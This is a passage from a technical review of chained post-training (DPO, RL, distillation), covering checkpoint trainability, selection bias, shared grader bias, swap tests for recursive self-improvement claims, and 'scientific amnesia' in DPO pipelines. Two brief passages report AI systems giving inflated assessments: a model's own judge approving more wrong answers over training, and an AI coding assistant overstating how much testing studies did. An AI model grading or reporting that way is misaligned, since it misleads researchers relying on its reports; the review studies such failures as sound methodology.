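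*Thomson* (2026) applies that idea. Its developers ran two stages of DPO to prepare a model for RL. They wanted to make single answers more reliable while preserving the model's ability to produce other good answers. On unfamiliar tasks, the DPO checkpoint earned more reward than its predecessor at every number of attempts they tried. This is evidence of the checkpoint's potential for RL, but it doesn't show how much RL then improved the model.

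An earlier report, *Tulu 3* (2024), compares RL from a supervised checkpoint with RL from a DPO checkpoint, on GSM8K alone. Both reached the same reward in training, but the DPO checkpoint needed less change to get there, and in that sense it was easier to train. The stronger starting point also usually gave better test results.

DPO can also make later RL easier by teaching skills other than problem-solving. In *Metis-SPECS*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Both responses in each DPO pair had the correct answer, but the rejected one broke the required format, for example by leaving out the markers around the reasoning. RL from the DPO checkpoint converged faster and more steadily than RL from a supervised checkpoint, and it reached higher final performance. The researchers suggest that the model had already learned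 the format, so RL could improve its reasoning instead. If so, a second round of DPO on format would add little.

### A longer sequence of stages

These comparisons cover one DPO run followed by one RL run. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) report a longer sequence for a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model. They first trained it to imitate a larger model's solutions (distillation), then applied DPO, two RL runs, more supervised fine-tuning and a third RL run. The averages below are over seven mathematics tests.

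| Stage | Average accuracy afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 56.3% | – |
| DPO | 56.0% | −0.3 |
| First RL run | 64.4% | +8.4 |
| Second RL run | 64.2% | −0.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and weight averaging | 70.0% | +5.8 |
| Third RL run | 72.8% | +2.7 |

DPO left the average almost unchanged, and the RL run after it produced the largest gain in the table. There was no parallel run without DPO, so we can't tell whether DPO prepared the model for that gain. Answer length also explains part of it. DPO made the model's answers much longer, and on one test their average length rose from about 41,000 tokens to 65,000 when the limit allowed it. The scores up to the second RL run used a limit of 61,440 tokens, so many of these answers would have been cut off. The first RL run trained the model under the same limit and made its answers much shorter.

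The second RL run produced no overall gain, and the researchers found that the model was still weak in particular areas of mathematics. They fine-tuned it on problems from those areas and averaged the resulting weights with earlier ones. A third RL run then produced gains on all seven tests. This suggests that a model that has stopped improving can become trainable again without starting over. But the third run also used a new method for crediting individual steps of a solution and a longer answer limit, so the recovery wasn't due to the checkpoint alone. The longer limit also applied to the scores in the last two rows.

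### Equal scores, unequal gains

Two studies of other training methods show more clearly that checkpoints with similar scores can differ in how much further training improves them. Both compare supervised fine-tuning with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher's assessment of them. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the two methods produced checkpoints with similar scores, but RL improved the distilled checkpoints substantially more across three models. For two of the three, longer supervised fine-tuning led to lower scores after RL. The distilled checkpoints had higher entropy, and *OPD Before RL* suggests that this left more room for exploration.

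*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found a similar advantage in mathematics. After 260 steps of RL, models that started from distillation scored between 38.5% and 43.1%, compared with 33.4% to 36.8% for those that started from supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models had stopped improving by step 100, while the distilled models were still improving at step 260, so a shorter test would have understated the difference. Checkpoints with about the same entropy gained different amounts from RL. Together with the Olmo 3 result, this shows that entropy alone is an unreliable measure of trainability.

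Developers can also design one training stage to prepare a model for the next. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) modifies supervised fine-tuning to correct for the mismatch between the example answers and the model's own. After the same RL, a 1.7-billion-parameter model prepared this way scored 18 points higher on logic problems than one prepared with ordinary fine-tuning. None of these three studies used DPO, but they suggest that keeping only the highest-scoring checkpoint from each round may discard one that would have learned more in the next.

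### Carrying a gain forward

A chain can also fail by losing its earlier gains. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) examined this in chains of RL runs, whereas other researchers at Meta studied DPO chains. Lin trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to solve programming problems, and a program gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Each chain had ten runs of 20 steps, and each later run started from the previous run's last checkpoint.

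Lin compared two RL methods. For each problem, both move the weights in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where y_i is one of the sampled answers and A_i is its weight in the update. In REINFORCE, A_i is simply the reward. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), it is the reward minus the average reward for that problem, and some versions also rescale it. If 4 of 16 answers pass, REINFORCE gives the passing answers a weight of 1 and ignores the others. GRPO gives the passing answers 0.75 and the failing ones −0.25, so it also makes failures less probable. If all 16 pass, REINFORCE still reinforces every one of them, while GRPO makes no change.

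Performance typically rose and then fell within a run. In one 200-step REINFORCE run, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps and then dropped almost to zero. In the 20-step runs, the average fall from the peak to the end was about 17 points with either method.

The methods differed more in where the chains finished. Over five chains with different random seeds, the 7-billion-parameter model ended at 11.8% with REINFORCE (95% interval 5.2 to 18.3) and 20.7% with GRPO (15.7 to 25.1). The 3-billion-parameter model ended at 4.9% with REINFORCE (2.1 to 9.5) and 6.8% with GRPO. Since the drop within each run was about the same, Lin attributes GRPO's advantage at the larger size to better carryover between runs. The averages for each position in the chain broadly fit this explanation. Both methods ended the second to fourth runs at about 16%, but from the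 fifth run onwards GRPO averaged about 23% and REINFORCE about 17%. But the two intervals at the larger size overlap slightly, and the GRPO runs also differed in one other setting.

Choosing a better checkpoint to pass on had a similar effect. Lin passed on the checkpoint from each run's peak and used the time of that peak to shorten the next run. With REINFORCE, the larger model then finished at 22.2% (14.1 to 28.0) over three chains. With GRPO, the same rule helped in two of three chains, but the third fell from 33% to zero in its last run.

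The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 25.0%, so by this measure even the better chains ended below their starting point. But the measure is uncertain, because REINFORCE chains of five runs averaged 12.3% in one of Lin's comparisons and 41.5% when Lin tested the final checkpoints again on held-out problems of the same kind. An untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 37.7% and 34.2% in the same two evaluations, so a change in problem difficulty doesn't explain the difference.

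A model can keep its earlier gains without being easier to train again. If it rises from 40% to 46% and stays there through the next run, it has kept its whole gain but is no longer trainable. A model that falls back to 40% and then gains ten points in the next run has lost its earlier gain but still learns well. Lin's chains suggest that GRPO is better at keeping gains, but they don't show that its later checkpoints would learn more from a given run than its earlier ones.

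Another of Lin's experiments comes closer to testing trainability. Lin took three checkpoints from the 200-step run and put each through the same new 20-step training run.

| Starting checkpoint | Pass rate at the start | Pass rate at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 50, near the peak | 63% | 81% | +18 |
| Step 100, declining | 31% | 77% | +46 |
| Step 150, collapsed | 41% | 0% | −41 |

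Lin emphasises that the peak checkpoint kept improving while the collapsed one couldn't recover. The peak checkpoint had the highest final score of the three, but the declining one gained the most points and was also ahead in log-odds. There was only one run from each checkpoint, and pass rates varied a great deal within a run. Averaged over all 20 steps, the pass rates were 27%, 31% and 24%, which differ much less than the final scores do.

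## What a chain of runs can and cannot show

Lin applied one fixed training run to three checkpoints, which tests how trainable each checkpoint is. Testing whether the training process has improved requires applying an early and a late process to the same checkpoint. Most studies of chains only report how each new checkpoint scored. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng explain why those scores can't settle the question. Luck or a biased grader can produce part of a measured gain. Even perfectly accurate scores wouldn't be enough, because a chain changes the checkpoint and the training process together.

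### Gains from keeping the best score

Suppose a program proposes 99 changes to a model, one after another, and none of them affects the model's quality. The program scores each changed model on a fixed set of problems and keeps the change if the score is higher than the current model's. Every score contains some random error, so a few of the useless changes will look like improvements.

A short calculation gives the expected number. The first changed model replaces the original if it has the higher of two scores, which happens half the time. The next one must have the highest of three scores, and the chance of that is 1/3. The last must have the highest of 100. Adding up these chances gives

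$$\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1{100}\approx 4.2$$

so the program accepts about four useless changes.

The program ends with the model that had the highest of 100 scores. If the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed, that score is on average 2.51 standard deviations too high, while the original model's score is on average correct. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, the program reports an average gain of about 7.5 points, although the expected gain on new problems is zero.

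Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this a null loop. Its false gain depends on how many models the program scores, not on how many rounds it divides them into. DPO teams also score many models to choose settings and decide when to stop training. A team might run three rounds, save ten checkpoints in each, and keep whichever has scored highest so far. Including the original, that makes 31 models, and the highest of 31 independent scores is on average about 2.06 standard deviations too high. With the same 3-point error, useless training would appear to gain about 6 points, as much as the programming team gained in its first round.

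In practice the errors aren't independent. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other and are tested on the same problems, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together. If all the errors were identical, the program would never accept a useless change. The null loop is therefore a reference point, not an estimate of the false gain in any real chain.

Selection does distort real results, though. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite Athanor, an automated system for post-training research, whose developers re-evaluated 23 of its best candidates with new random seeds. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. The results of the DPO chains that Lin, Wang and colleagues ran at Meta could be distorted in the same way, because the reported figures are the highest scores reached during training.

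The remedy is to test the final model on at least one set of problems that the team has left unused until it has made all its decisions, including the choice of β and when to stop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that once test scores influence the next update, they have become development data, even if the test problems stay hidden.

### A grader that shares the judge's bias

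New problems remove the effect of luck, but the final grader may still share a bias with the judge that labelled the training pairs. Chen, Zhu and Zheng write b for the amount by which the training judge overrates a system, and λ (lambda) for how strongly the final grader shares that bias. If all other grading errors average out, then on average

$$\text{measured gain}=\text{true gain}+\lambda\,\big[b(\text{final})-b(\text{original})\big]$$

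For example, a chain might raise the true quality of a model's answers by 2 points and also make them longer. If the training judge is biased towards long answers, the extra length might add 5 points to its grades, for a measured gain of 7. The gain would also be 7 when the same judge grades answers to new prompts (λ = 1), because long answers get the same bonus there. It would be 5 with a different judge that has 60% of the bias, and 2 on a test suite whose scores don't depend on length.

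A grader from another developer isn't necessarily independent. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe an experiment by Zhou (2026) in which a model's own judge passed 72% of its answers at the start of training and 94% at the end. The share that matched the hidden correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers.

To estimate λ, researchers need a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as executable tests, a panel of experts or a fixed set of labelled answers. Such a reference is easier to find in programming than in general chat, where even people may favour long answers.

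If the judge changes between rounds, its grades are no longer on one scale. When the average grade rises, the answers may have improved, or the judge may be giving higher grades to answers of the same quality, as it did in the meta-rewarding chain. Scoring every checkpoint with one fixed grader removes this ambiguity, but any bias in that grader remains.

### One improver for each checkpoint

If every score is exact, the programming team's first round raised its model from 40 to 46, and its second raised it from 46 to 50. We can call the first-round process the early improver and the second-round process the late improver. Either improver could be applied to either starting model, which makes four combinations, but the chain ran only two of them. The last two columns of the table give invented gains for all four combinations under different assumptions about the improver.

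| Improver | Starting model | Did the chain run this? | Gain if the improver is no better | Gain if the improver is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Original, at 40 | Yes | 6 | 6 |
| Late | Later checkpoint, at 46 | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Late | Original, at 40 | No | 6 | 9 |
| Early | Later checkpoint, at 46 | No | 4 | 2 |

If the later improver is no better than the early one, both add 6 points to the original model and 4 to the later checkpoint. The second round then gained less only because the later checkpoint was harder to improve. If the later improver is better, it adds 3 more points than the early one to the original model and 2 more to the later checkpoint. The second round still gained less than the first because the later checkpoint was so much harder to improve.

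The team sees scores of 40, 46 and 50 in both cases. It would also see these scores if the improver had become worse and gained only 3 points when starting from the original, compared with 6 for the early improver.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove a general version of this result for chains in which the state of the model, including its history, determines which improver comes next. For any set of gains that each improver would make from each checkpoint, we can write down an alternative set in which every improver gains whatever the chain's actual improver gained from that checkpoint, so the choice of improver makes no difference. The two sets agree on every combination of improver and checkpoint that the chain runs, so data from the chain can't distinguish them. Repeating the chain a hundred times would measure the 6 and the 4 very precisely, but it would not measure the other two gains at all.

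There are exceptions. If a team draws β at random before each round, repeated runs from one checkpoint will use different recipes, and the team can compare them directly. A strong enough assumption can also fill in the missing gains. If an unchanged process always added the same amount to the log-odds, as in the idealised chain, the team's scores (additions of 0.25 and 0.16) would mean that the improver got worse. But real benchmarks don't follow that formula closely enough to support that conclusion.

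A swap test measures the missing gains. It applies the early and the late improver to the same checkpoint with the same budget, then scores the resulting models on held-out problems. Both runs must start from the same weights, not just the same score. One test supports a claim about only one starting model, because an improver could do better than the other on the original model and worse on the later checkpoint. The gains themselves also matter, as *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* notes, because a late improver that makes the model 2 points worse still beats an early one that makes it 5 points worse.

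### Swapping the parts of a DPO round

The proof assumes that researchers can detach an improver from one model and apply it to another. In a DPO chain this takes some care, because the latest checkpoint can have four roles in the next round. It provides the starting weights, serves as the reference policy in the loss, and generates the responses. In a self-rewarding chain it also judges them.

A training script can usually load a different model for each role, so researchers can change one part at a time:

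| Part to swap | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Training starts from the original or the late checkpoint | Reference policy, pairs, recipe |
| Reference policy | The loss takes its reference log-probabilities from the original or the late checkpoint | Starting weights, pairs, recipe |
| Sampler | The original or the late checkpoint writes responses to the same prompts | Starting weights, reference policy, judge, recipe, number of pairs |
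| Judge | The early or the late judge labels the same stored responses | Starting weights, reference policy, recipe, number of pairs |
| Recipe | Training uses the early or the late settings | Starting weights, reference policy, pairs |

Five parts, each early or late, give 32 combinations. An ordinary chain runs two of them, all early and all late.

Changing only the starting weights mainly measures how far training gets in a limited number of steps, because in the ideal case both starting points lead to the same final model. Suppose the late checkpoint is the reference policy but training starts from the original model, and the late checkpoint gives the preferred response in a pair a log-probability lead over the rejected one that is 10 units larger than the original's. The difference between the log-ratios then starts at −10 instead of 0. With β at 0.1, the pair's σ factor starts at 0.731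 instead of 0.5, and training pushes the original model towards preferences the late checkpoint already has. For most purposes, it is more useful to treat the reference policy as part of the starting model and change both together, as Roe and colleagues did in their restarts.

To isolate the effect of the reference policy, researchers need to hold the starting weights and the pairs fixed. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites Xiong and colleagues' experiment as evidence that a moving reference works better than a fixed one. But after the first round the two chains had different checkpoints, so later rounds also differed in their starting weights and responses. Researchers can't use the training loss to compare the chains either, because, as *TPMM-DPO* notes, the objective changes whenever the reference does. Each round that uses its starting checkpoint as the reference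 begins with a loss of 0.693, however good the model already is.

The sampler can change the outcome even when the reference and the judge stay the same. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study a relative of DPO called identity preference optimisation, whose ideal solution is

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{c\,w(y)}$$

Here w(y) is the average rate at which response y wins against responses from the sampler, and c sets the size of the update. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C. A beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, and B beats C in 90%. If the sampler produces C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, A's average win rate is 0.59 and B's is 0.81 (a response wins half of its comparisons with itself), so training favours B. If the sampler instead produces B 80% of the time and the others 10% each, A's rate is still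 0.59 but B's falls to 0.53, so training favours A, even though the preferences of the people or program judging the responses have not changed.

This reversal can't happen if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model that DPO assumes. Chen, He and colleagues also analyse repeated rounds in which both the sampler and the reference follow the latest model. They find that, with some settings, the model swings back and forth between responses or concentrates on very few of them, and that DPO behaves similarly. The parts of a round can therefore interact, so the effects of swapping them one at a time may not add up to the effect of swapping them all.

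The result of a sampler swap is hard to interpret. If the late checkpoint writes responses for the original model, the original may gain more simply because it learns from a stronger model. This counts as improver gain, since a later improver achieved more from the same start. But it may only show that a strong model can teach a weaker one, which is poor evidence that the late checkpoint can improve itself further. A stricter test has the model in training write its own responses in both runs and swaps only the judge and the recipe.

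A late improver can also be at a disadvantage on the original model, because its judge may have adapted to better answers and its β may suit a more confident model. Researchers can check for this by repeating the swap on several starting models, as *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends. The paper also recommends testing the improvers once on identical data and once on data that each collects within the same limits. In a DPO chain, identical data would mean one stored set of pairs, which tests only the recipe. If the late improver does better only when each improver makes its own pairs, its advantage probably depends on the sampler or the judge.

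### Controls and the explanations they rule out

A rising score can have many causes, and each control tests for one or two of them.

| Control | What researchers do | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out scoring | Test on problems that no one used for training or for any choice | The best score was lucky |
| Equal task difficulty | Use the same test after every round, and training problems of similar difficulty | The problems became easier or harder |
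| Shuffled labels | Run the loop with the preferred response in each pair chosen at random | The score would have risen whatever the judge preferred |
| Reruns | Repeat the whole chain from the original model with new random seeds | One chain was lucky |
| One longer run at equal compute | Spend the chain's entire budget on a single round | Extra computation produced the gain |
| Frozen improver | Run a second chain that keeps the first-round improver throughout | An unchanging process would have done as well |
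| Reset control | Perform a later round from the original model | The later round's gain depended on its starting checkpoint |
| Swap test | Apply an early and a late improver to one checkpoint at equal budget | A different starting checkpoint explains the difference in gains |

The reset control and the swap test overlap. A late round run from the original model and a first round with the same budget supply the two halves of a swap test.

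A frozen-improver control tests whether letting the improver change was worthwhile over a whole chain. For the programming team, the control would repeat the first-round process at every step. If both chains share their first round, they start the second from the same checkpoint, so the second round also serves as a swap test. From the third round onwards, the chains start from different checkpoints, so a difference between them could come from the improver, the model it is working on, or both.

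A round's score depends on how difficult its problems are as well as on the model. In the main experiment by Lin, Wang and colleagues, the three steps used easy, hard and medium problems in that order, so a fall in the score needn't mean the training got worse. Using the same test after every round avoids this problem. If training also has to move through different subjects, researchers can run several chains with the subjects in different orders.

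*Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) gives an example of a shuffled-label control for a single round of DPO. One version of the training data pairs valid responses at random and randomly labels one response in each pair as preferred. It uses the same 1,513 prompts, response pool and DPO settings as the full method, with three random seeds for each version. If a model trained on the random labels improves as much as one trained with the full method, the judge's information can't explain the gain. In a chain of runs, this control can also show how much of the reported gain comes from choosing the best checkpoint, provided the team chooses it the same way in both the control and the real run.

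Equal compute is difficult to define. The experiment in *AIPO* held the total number of pairs constant, which comes close to comparing a chain with one longer run. But two pipelines can use the same number of pairs and different amounts of resources. One may sample 4 responses per pair and the other 30, or one may grade each response once and the other 11 times. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends setting a separate limit for each resource, such as training compute, checking and human time, and reporting what each run actually used. The resources used to develop a better improver should be counted separately, because a team develops it once and may use it many times.

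A swap test also needs reruns, although they are expensive. If the gain from a single round has a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, then with n runs of each improver, the difference between their average gains has a standard error of 3√(2/n). Three runs of each give a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a true advantage of 3 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Eight runs of each give a standard error of 1.5 points. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a same-start comparison with three runs of each improver and reports the result as inconclusive. Testing one finished checkpoint with several evaluation seeds measures only the noise in scoring, so it doesn't address the variation between training runs.

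Evidence of compounding requires a series of swap tests in which the differences grow. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* proposes an extra control. The late improver revises itself twice from the same state, first with everything it has learned and then with its knowledge frozen at an earlier point. If the first revision works better, the new knowledge helped to produce the next improver.

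A successful swap test also doesn't show whether the system or an engineer made the improvement. Crediting the system requires records that it produced the new improver and used it.

### How often studies run these tests

Chen, Zhu and Zheng counted how many published studies report such evidence. They searched for preprints up to 17 October 2026 whose title or abstract used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. Of the 173 they found, 114 ran an improvement loop and evaluated it, and 90 of those described their own system as recursively self-improving. The table covers these 90.

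| Evidence reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Final system tested at least partly beyond the development tasks, or with the separation unstated | 81 of 90 |
| Final system tested on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 |
| Comparison with another method at an equal budget | 33 of 90 |
| At least two full runs of the loop, each tested beyond the development tasks | 20 of 90 |
| Shuffled feedback or a similar control | 17 of 90 |
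| Tests across rounds, among studies that claim accumulating gains | 27 of 45 |
| Early and late improvers compared from the same start at an equal budget, among studies that claim a better improver | 4 of 26 |

Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 made a relevant comparison, and the proposed process came out ahead in 22 of those. But most of these comparisons don't isolate the improver. Besides the four matched swap tests, three studies used the same starting system without stating that the budgets were equal. Seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one over a whole run. Nine did something else, such as freezing the evaluator or comparing their system with a different method. The remaining three studies reported no comparison. The lack of a matched swap test in 22 of the 26 studies doesn't show that their improvers failed to get better.

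The count of four is more reliable than most of the other figures. A second person coded all the improver comparisons without seeing the first set of codes, and the two agreed on the type of comparison in 81% of cases. Chen, Zhu and Zheng adopted the second person's codes, then applied a stricter rule that everything except the improver must be identical at the start. They excluded one of the 26 studies from the matched swap tests under this rule, so a looser rule would give a count of five. With so few studies, the 95% interval for the proportion runs from 6% to 34%.

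For most other items, an AI assistant proposed the codes, and no person checked them one by one. A human coder independently coded a random sample of 30 studies. The two sets of codes disagreed 177 times, and a third reader, who didn't know which set was which, sided with the human in 174 of those cases. The assistant had credited studies with more testing of their final systems than they had done. After correction, 45% of the 22 sampled studies that called their own systems recursively self-improving had tested on tasks not used for selection, and 14% had at least two tested reruns, compared with 60% and 22% in the full census. The true gap between what studies claim and what they test may therefore be wider than the table shows.

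The search also covers only work that uses the phrase, so it misses many of the DPO chains described in earlier sections. As a check, Chen, Zhu and Zheng coded 20 well-known works, including the self-rewarding and meta-rewarding chains, that *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had selected as representative. Eight of the 20 claim to produce a better improver, and one of those eight reports a same-start comparison at an equal budget.

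## Whether the pipeline learns how to train

A team could get better at choosing settings for each round of DPO even if the data generation and the judge never changed. After a few rounds, it might learn that a high learning rate ruins the model's performance on string-handling problems, and stop using one. If nobody keeps or consults a record of past rounds, the team has to find this out again.

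Lin and colleagues built a DPO pipeline to study this problem, which they call scientific amnesia. In an amnesic pipeline, later rounds don't benefit from what earlier rounds revealed about how to train. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it had learned. A model in an amnesic pipeline may keep all its abilities and improve in every round, even though the pipeline repeats the same training mistakes.

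### Five measurements of amnesia

Lin and colleagues propose five ways to detect the problem. The examples in the table are invented.

| Measurement | What it captures | A sign of amnesia |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated-failure rate | Share of later rounds that reuse settings that already did badly on similar problems | A learning rate fails in round 2, and the pipeline picks it again in round 5 |
| Regret slope | How fast the total shortfall from the best known settings grows | Every round scores 10 points below the best known settings |
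| Transfer decay | Whether settings that worked on one kind of problem keep working on related kinds | Settings that worked on easy problems fail on medium ones |
| Rediscovery cost | Trials needed to find settings that an earlier round had already shown to be good | The pipeline takes six trials to find last month's best β |
| Curriculum sensitivity | How much the outcome changes when the same rounds come in a different order | Easy problems first ends at 60%, hard problems first at 45% |

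Total regret can never fall, but its curve flattens if the pipeline is learning. Shortfalls of 10, 10 and 10 points give totals of 10, 20 and 30, while shortfalls of 10, 5 and 2 give 10, 15 and 17. Transfer decay and curriculum sensitivity are less specific to amnesia than the other measurements because, even with perfect records, settings may fail to transfer when the new problems differ, and the order may matter because each round changes the model.

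### The pipeline

The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The problems came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks with tests. Lin and colleagues divided them into four subject areas and three levels of difficulty, then made 30 rounds ("campaigns" in their paper), each with separate training and test problems. In every round, the pipeline chooses settings, generates pairs, trains the model, scores it by running the code it writes, and records the outcome. Each later round starts from the previous round's final checkpoint, which also serves as the reference policy.

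They compared five ways of choosing the settings and kept the rest of the pipeline the same:

- **Random** picks from a grid of allowed settings and ignores past results.
- **Fixed schedule** lowers β by 10% and raises the learning rate by 15% each round, whatever the results.
- **Retrieval** looks up similar past rounds and reuses the settings that scored best.
- **Bayesian optimisation** fits a statistical model to past settings and scores, then favours settings whose predicted score is either high or very uncertain.
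- **MSCL** has a small language model read its records of past rounds and propose settings, with a written reason.

MSCL, the most elaborate, stores summaries of up to 16 rounds and a separate list of general principles, each of which needs support from about three rounds. The small model learns through its own version of DPO, which compares two sets of training settings instead of two responses and treats the higher-scoring set as the preferred one. It trains more often on rounds whose scores were further from the prediction. For example, a round that missed by 0.4 is about 2.3 times as likely to be reused as one that missed by 0.1. A penalty discourages changes to the weights that matter most for established principles.

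Lin and colleagues first tested all five methods in a simulation, in which a formula supplied the scores and no language model was trained. Over 30 rounds, MSCL and Bayesian optimisation averaged about 0.86 and the other three about 0.77. They treat this only as a check that the software works, since the formula rewards the kind of exploration that Bayesian optimisation does.

### One real round

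Each method then ran one round on easy problems from the subject area labelled "control". The scores are pass@1 on the training batches.

| Settings chosen by | First step | Last step | Highest of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.062 | 0.312 | 0.438 |
| Fixed schedule | 0.062 | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| Retrieval | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.562 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| MSCL | 0.062 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

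All five runs improved at some point, but the retrieval run ended where it began and the MSCL run ended at zero. The table lists the same settings for the fixed-schedule, retrieval and Bayesian optimisation runs (a β of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a nominal length of 200 steps), and all three used the same starting model and the same kind of problem. Their highest scores ranged from 0.375 to 0.562 and their last scores from 0.188 to 0.438, which gives a rough idea of the noise.

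### Three-round chains

In the main experiment, Lin and colleagues ran each method once, as a chain of three rounds. For each round, they report the highest score on any training batch. They label this score pass@4 in the table but pass@1 elsewhere.

| Settings chosen by | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Change, round 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.500 | 0.562 | 0.438 | −0.062 |
| Fixed schedule | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.688 | +0.125 |
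| Retrieval | 0.625 | 0.562 | 0.500 | −0.125 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 0.562 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.062 |
| MSCL | 0.688 | 0.500 | 0.625 | −0.062 |

Four of the five chains ended lower than they began. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence of scientific amnesia, because the pipeline didn't turn the results of earlier rounds into better training later.

The next chain moved between subject areas, from easy control problems to easy numeric problems and then easy string problems. Three of the five chains finished. In the other two, the program that launched the rounds stopped too early.

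| Settings chosen by | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Change, round 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.750 | −0.250 |
| Fixed schedule | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.750 | −0.250 |
| MSCL | 0.750 | 0.750 | 1.000 | +0.250 |

Finally, they repeated the original sequence with up to three random seeds per method, and 13 of the 15 chains finished. The table gives averages.

| Settings chosen by | Finished chains | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Change, round 1 to 3 |
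|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.750 | 0.000 |
| Fixed schedule | 3 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.000 |
| Retrieval | 3 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.833 | +0.167 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 3 | 0.833 | 0.750 | 0.750 | −0.083 |
| MSCL | 2 | 0.875 | 0.750 | 0.750 | −0.125 |

The methods ranked differently each time. Retrieval fell the most in the main experiment but rose the most in the repeats. The fixed schedule was the only method that rose in the main experiment, and it did not change in the repeats.

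### Whether the falling scores show amnesia

Lin and colleagues call the main chain homogeneous because all three rounds used control problems, but the difficulty of those problems varied. An unchanged model would probably have scored lower on the medium problems of the third round than on the easy ones of the first.

The changes are also very small for the scale. Scores in the main chain move in steps of one sixteenth (0.0625), and three of the four falls are one step, while the fourth is two. If each chain were equally likely to rise or fall, there would still be a 19% chance that at least four of the five would fall.

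Taking the highest batch score adds more noise. Suppose a model's success rate stays at 25% throughout a round and each batch score averages 16 attempts. The highest of 50 such scores would be about 0.51 on average, roughly twice the true rate. The highest of 200 would be about 0.57, so a method that chose longer training could gain a whole step without producing a better model. The next round starts from the final checkpoint rather than the peak, and in MSCL's single round the score had fallen from 0.500 to zero by that checkpoint.

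In the later chains the scores move in steps of 0.25, as if each one averaged only four results. If so, an unchanging model's highest score over 50 batches would be 0.75 in about 75% of rounds, 1.00 in 18% and 0.50 in 7%. The averages and standard deviations for the repeated chains imply that 34 of the 39 scores were 0.75, four were 1.00 and one was 0.50. Models that learned nothing could therefore have produced much the same table, though this doesn't prove that they learned nothing. Retrieval's lead comes from only two steps of 0.25 across three chains. In the mixed chain, the random and fixed-schedule runs began at 1.000, so their scores couldn't rise.

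More problems would help, but the 164 problems are split into 12 groups, so each group has fewer than 14 on average to divide between training and testing. The 30 rounds must therefore reuse the same few problems. The real chains used only five of the groups.

Even precise scores wouldn't settle the matter, because a falling score doesn't measure amnesia. Random selection is amnesic by design, yet its score fell by the same amount as those of Bayesian optimisation and MSCL, which both use past results. The only score that rose was that of the fixed schedule, which can't learn from results either, so accumulated knowledge can't explain the rise. Lin and colleagues call the schedule conservative and suggest that smooth changes are more robust than reactive ones. But the schedule lowers β and raises the learning rate, and both adjustments allow the model to change more. Two rounds of adjustment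 from the settings in the single-round test would bring β from 0.1 to 0.081 and raise the learning rate by 32%. The rise could have come from these larger updates or from chance.

The methods that do use past results also had few to learn from. A three-round chain provides one result before the second round and two before the third. MSCL's principles need about three supporting rounds, so none could have formed from the chain itself in time to guide it.

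The five measurements could have provided more direct evidence, but Lin and colleagues report none of them for the real chains. The only regret figures come from the simulation. Lin and colleagues cite the mixed chain as a sign that the order of rounds matters, but that chain used different problems, not the same problems in a different order. They also ran no reset control, so a checkpoint that had become harder to train could also explain a lower score.

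Lin and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including the small number of seeds, the unfinished chains, the short sequences and the use of training batches instead of a separate test at the end of each round. They don't claim that any method of choosing settings is better than another. But they rate the evidence that amnesia occurred as moderate, which seems too high given that a forgetful method did best and the scores can barely register a change.

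The distinction between improving a checkpoint and learning how to improve one doesn't depend on these scores. The practical advice to check whether each round makes the next one easier to train doesn't depend on them either. The chains give no evidence that knowledge about training builds up just because a team keeps training, so a team that wants to claim this needs to test for it.

### Pipelines that keep records

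AI agents can now run much of post-training, choosing the data, launching the jobs and reading the results. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) and *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describe three such systems, which differ in what they carry over from one run to the next.

| System | What later work inherits | Where later training starts | Comparison with and without memory |
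|---|---|---|---|
| Sage-Evolve | Conclusions, failed attempts and useful training data | The base model, every time | No |
| RSIGym | Nothing from other runs | The same initial model in each run of the main experiment | No |
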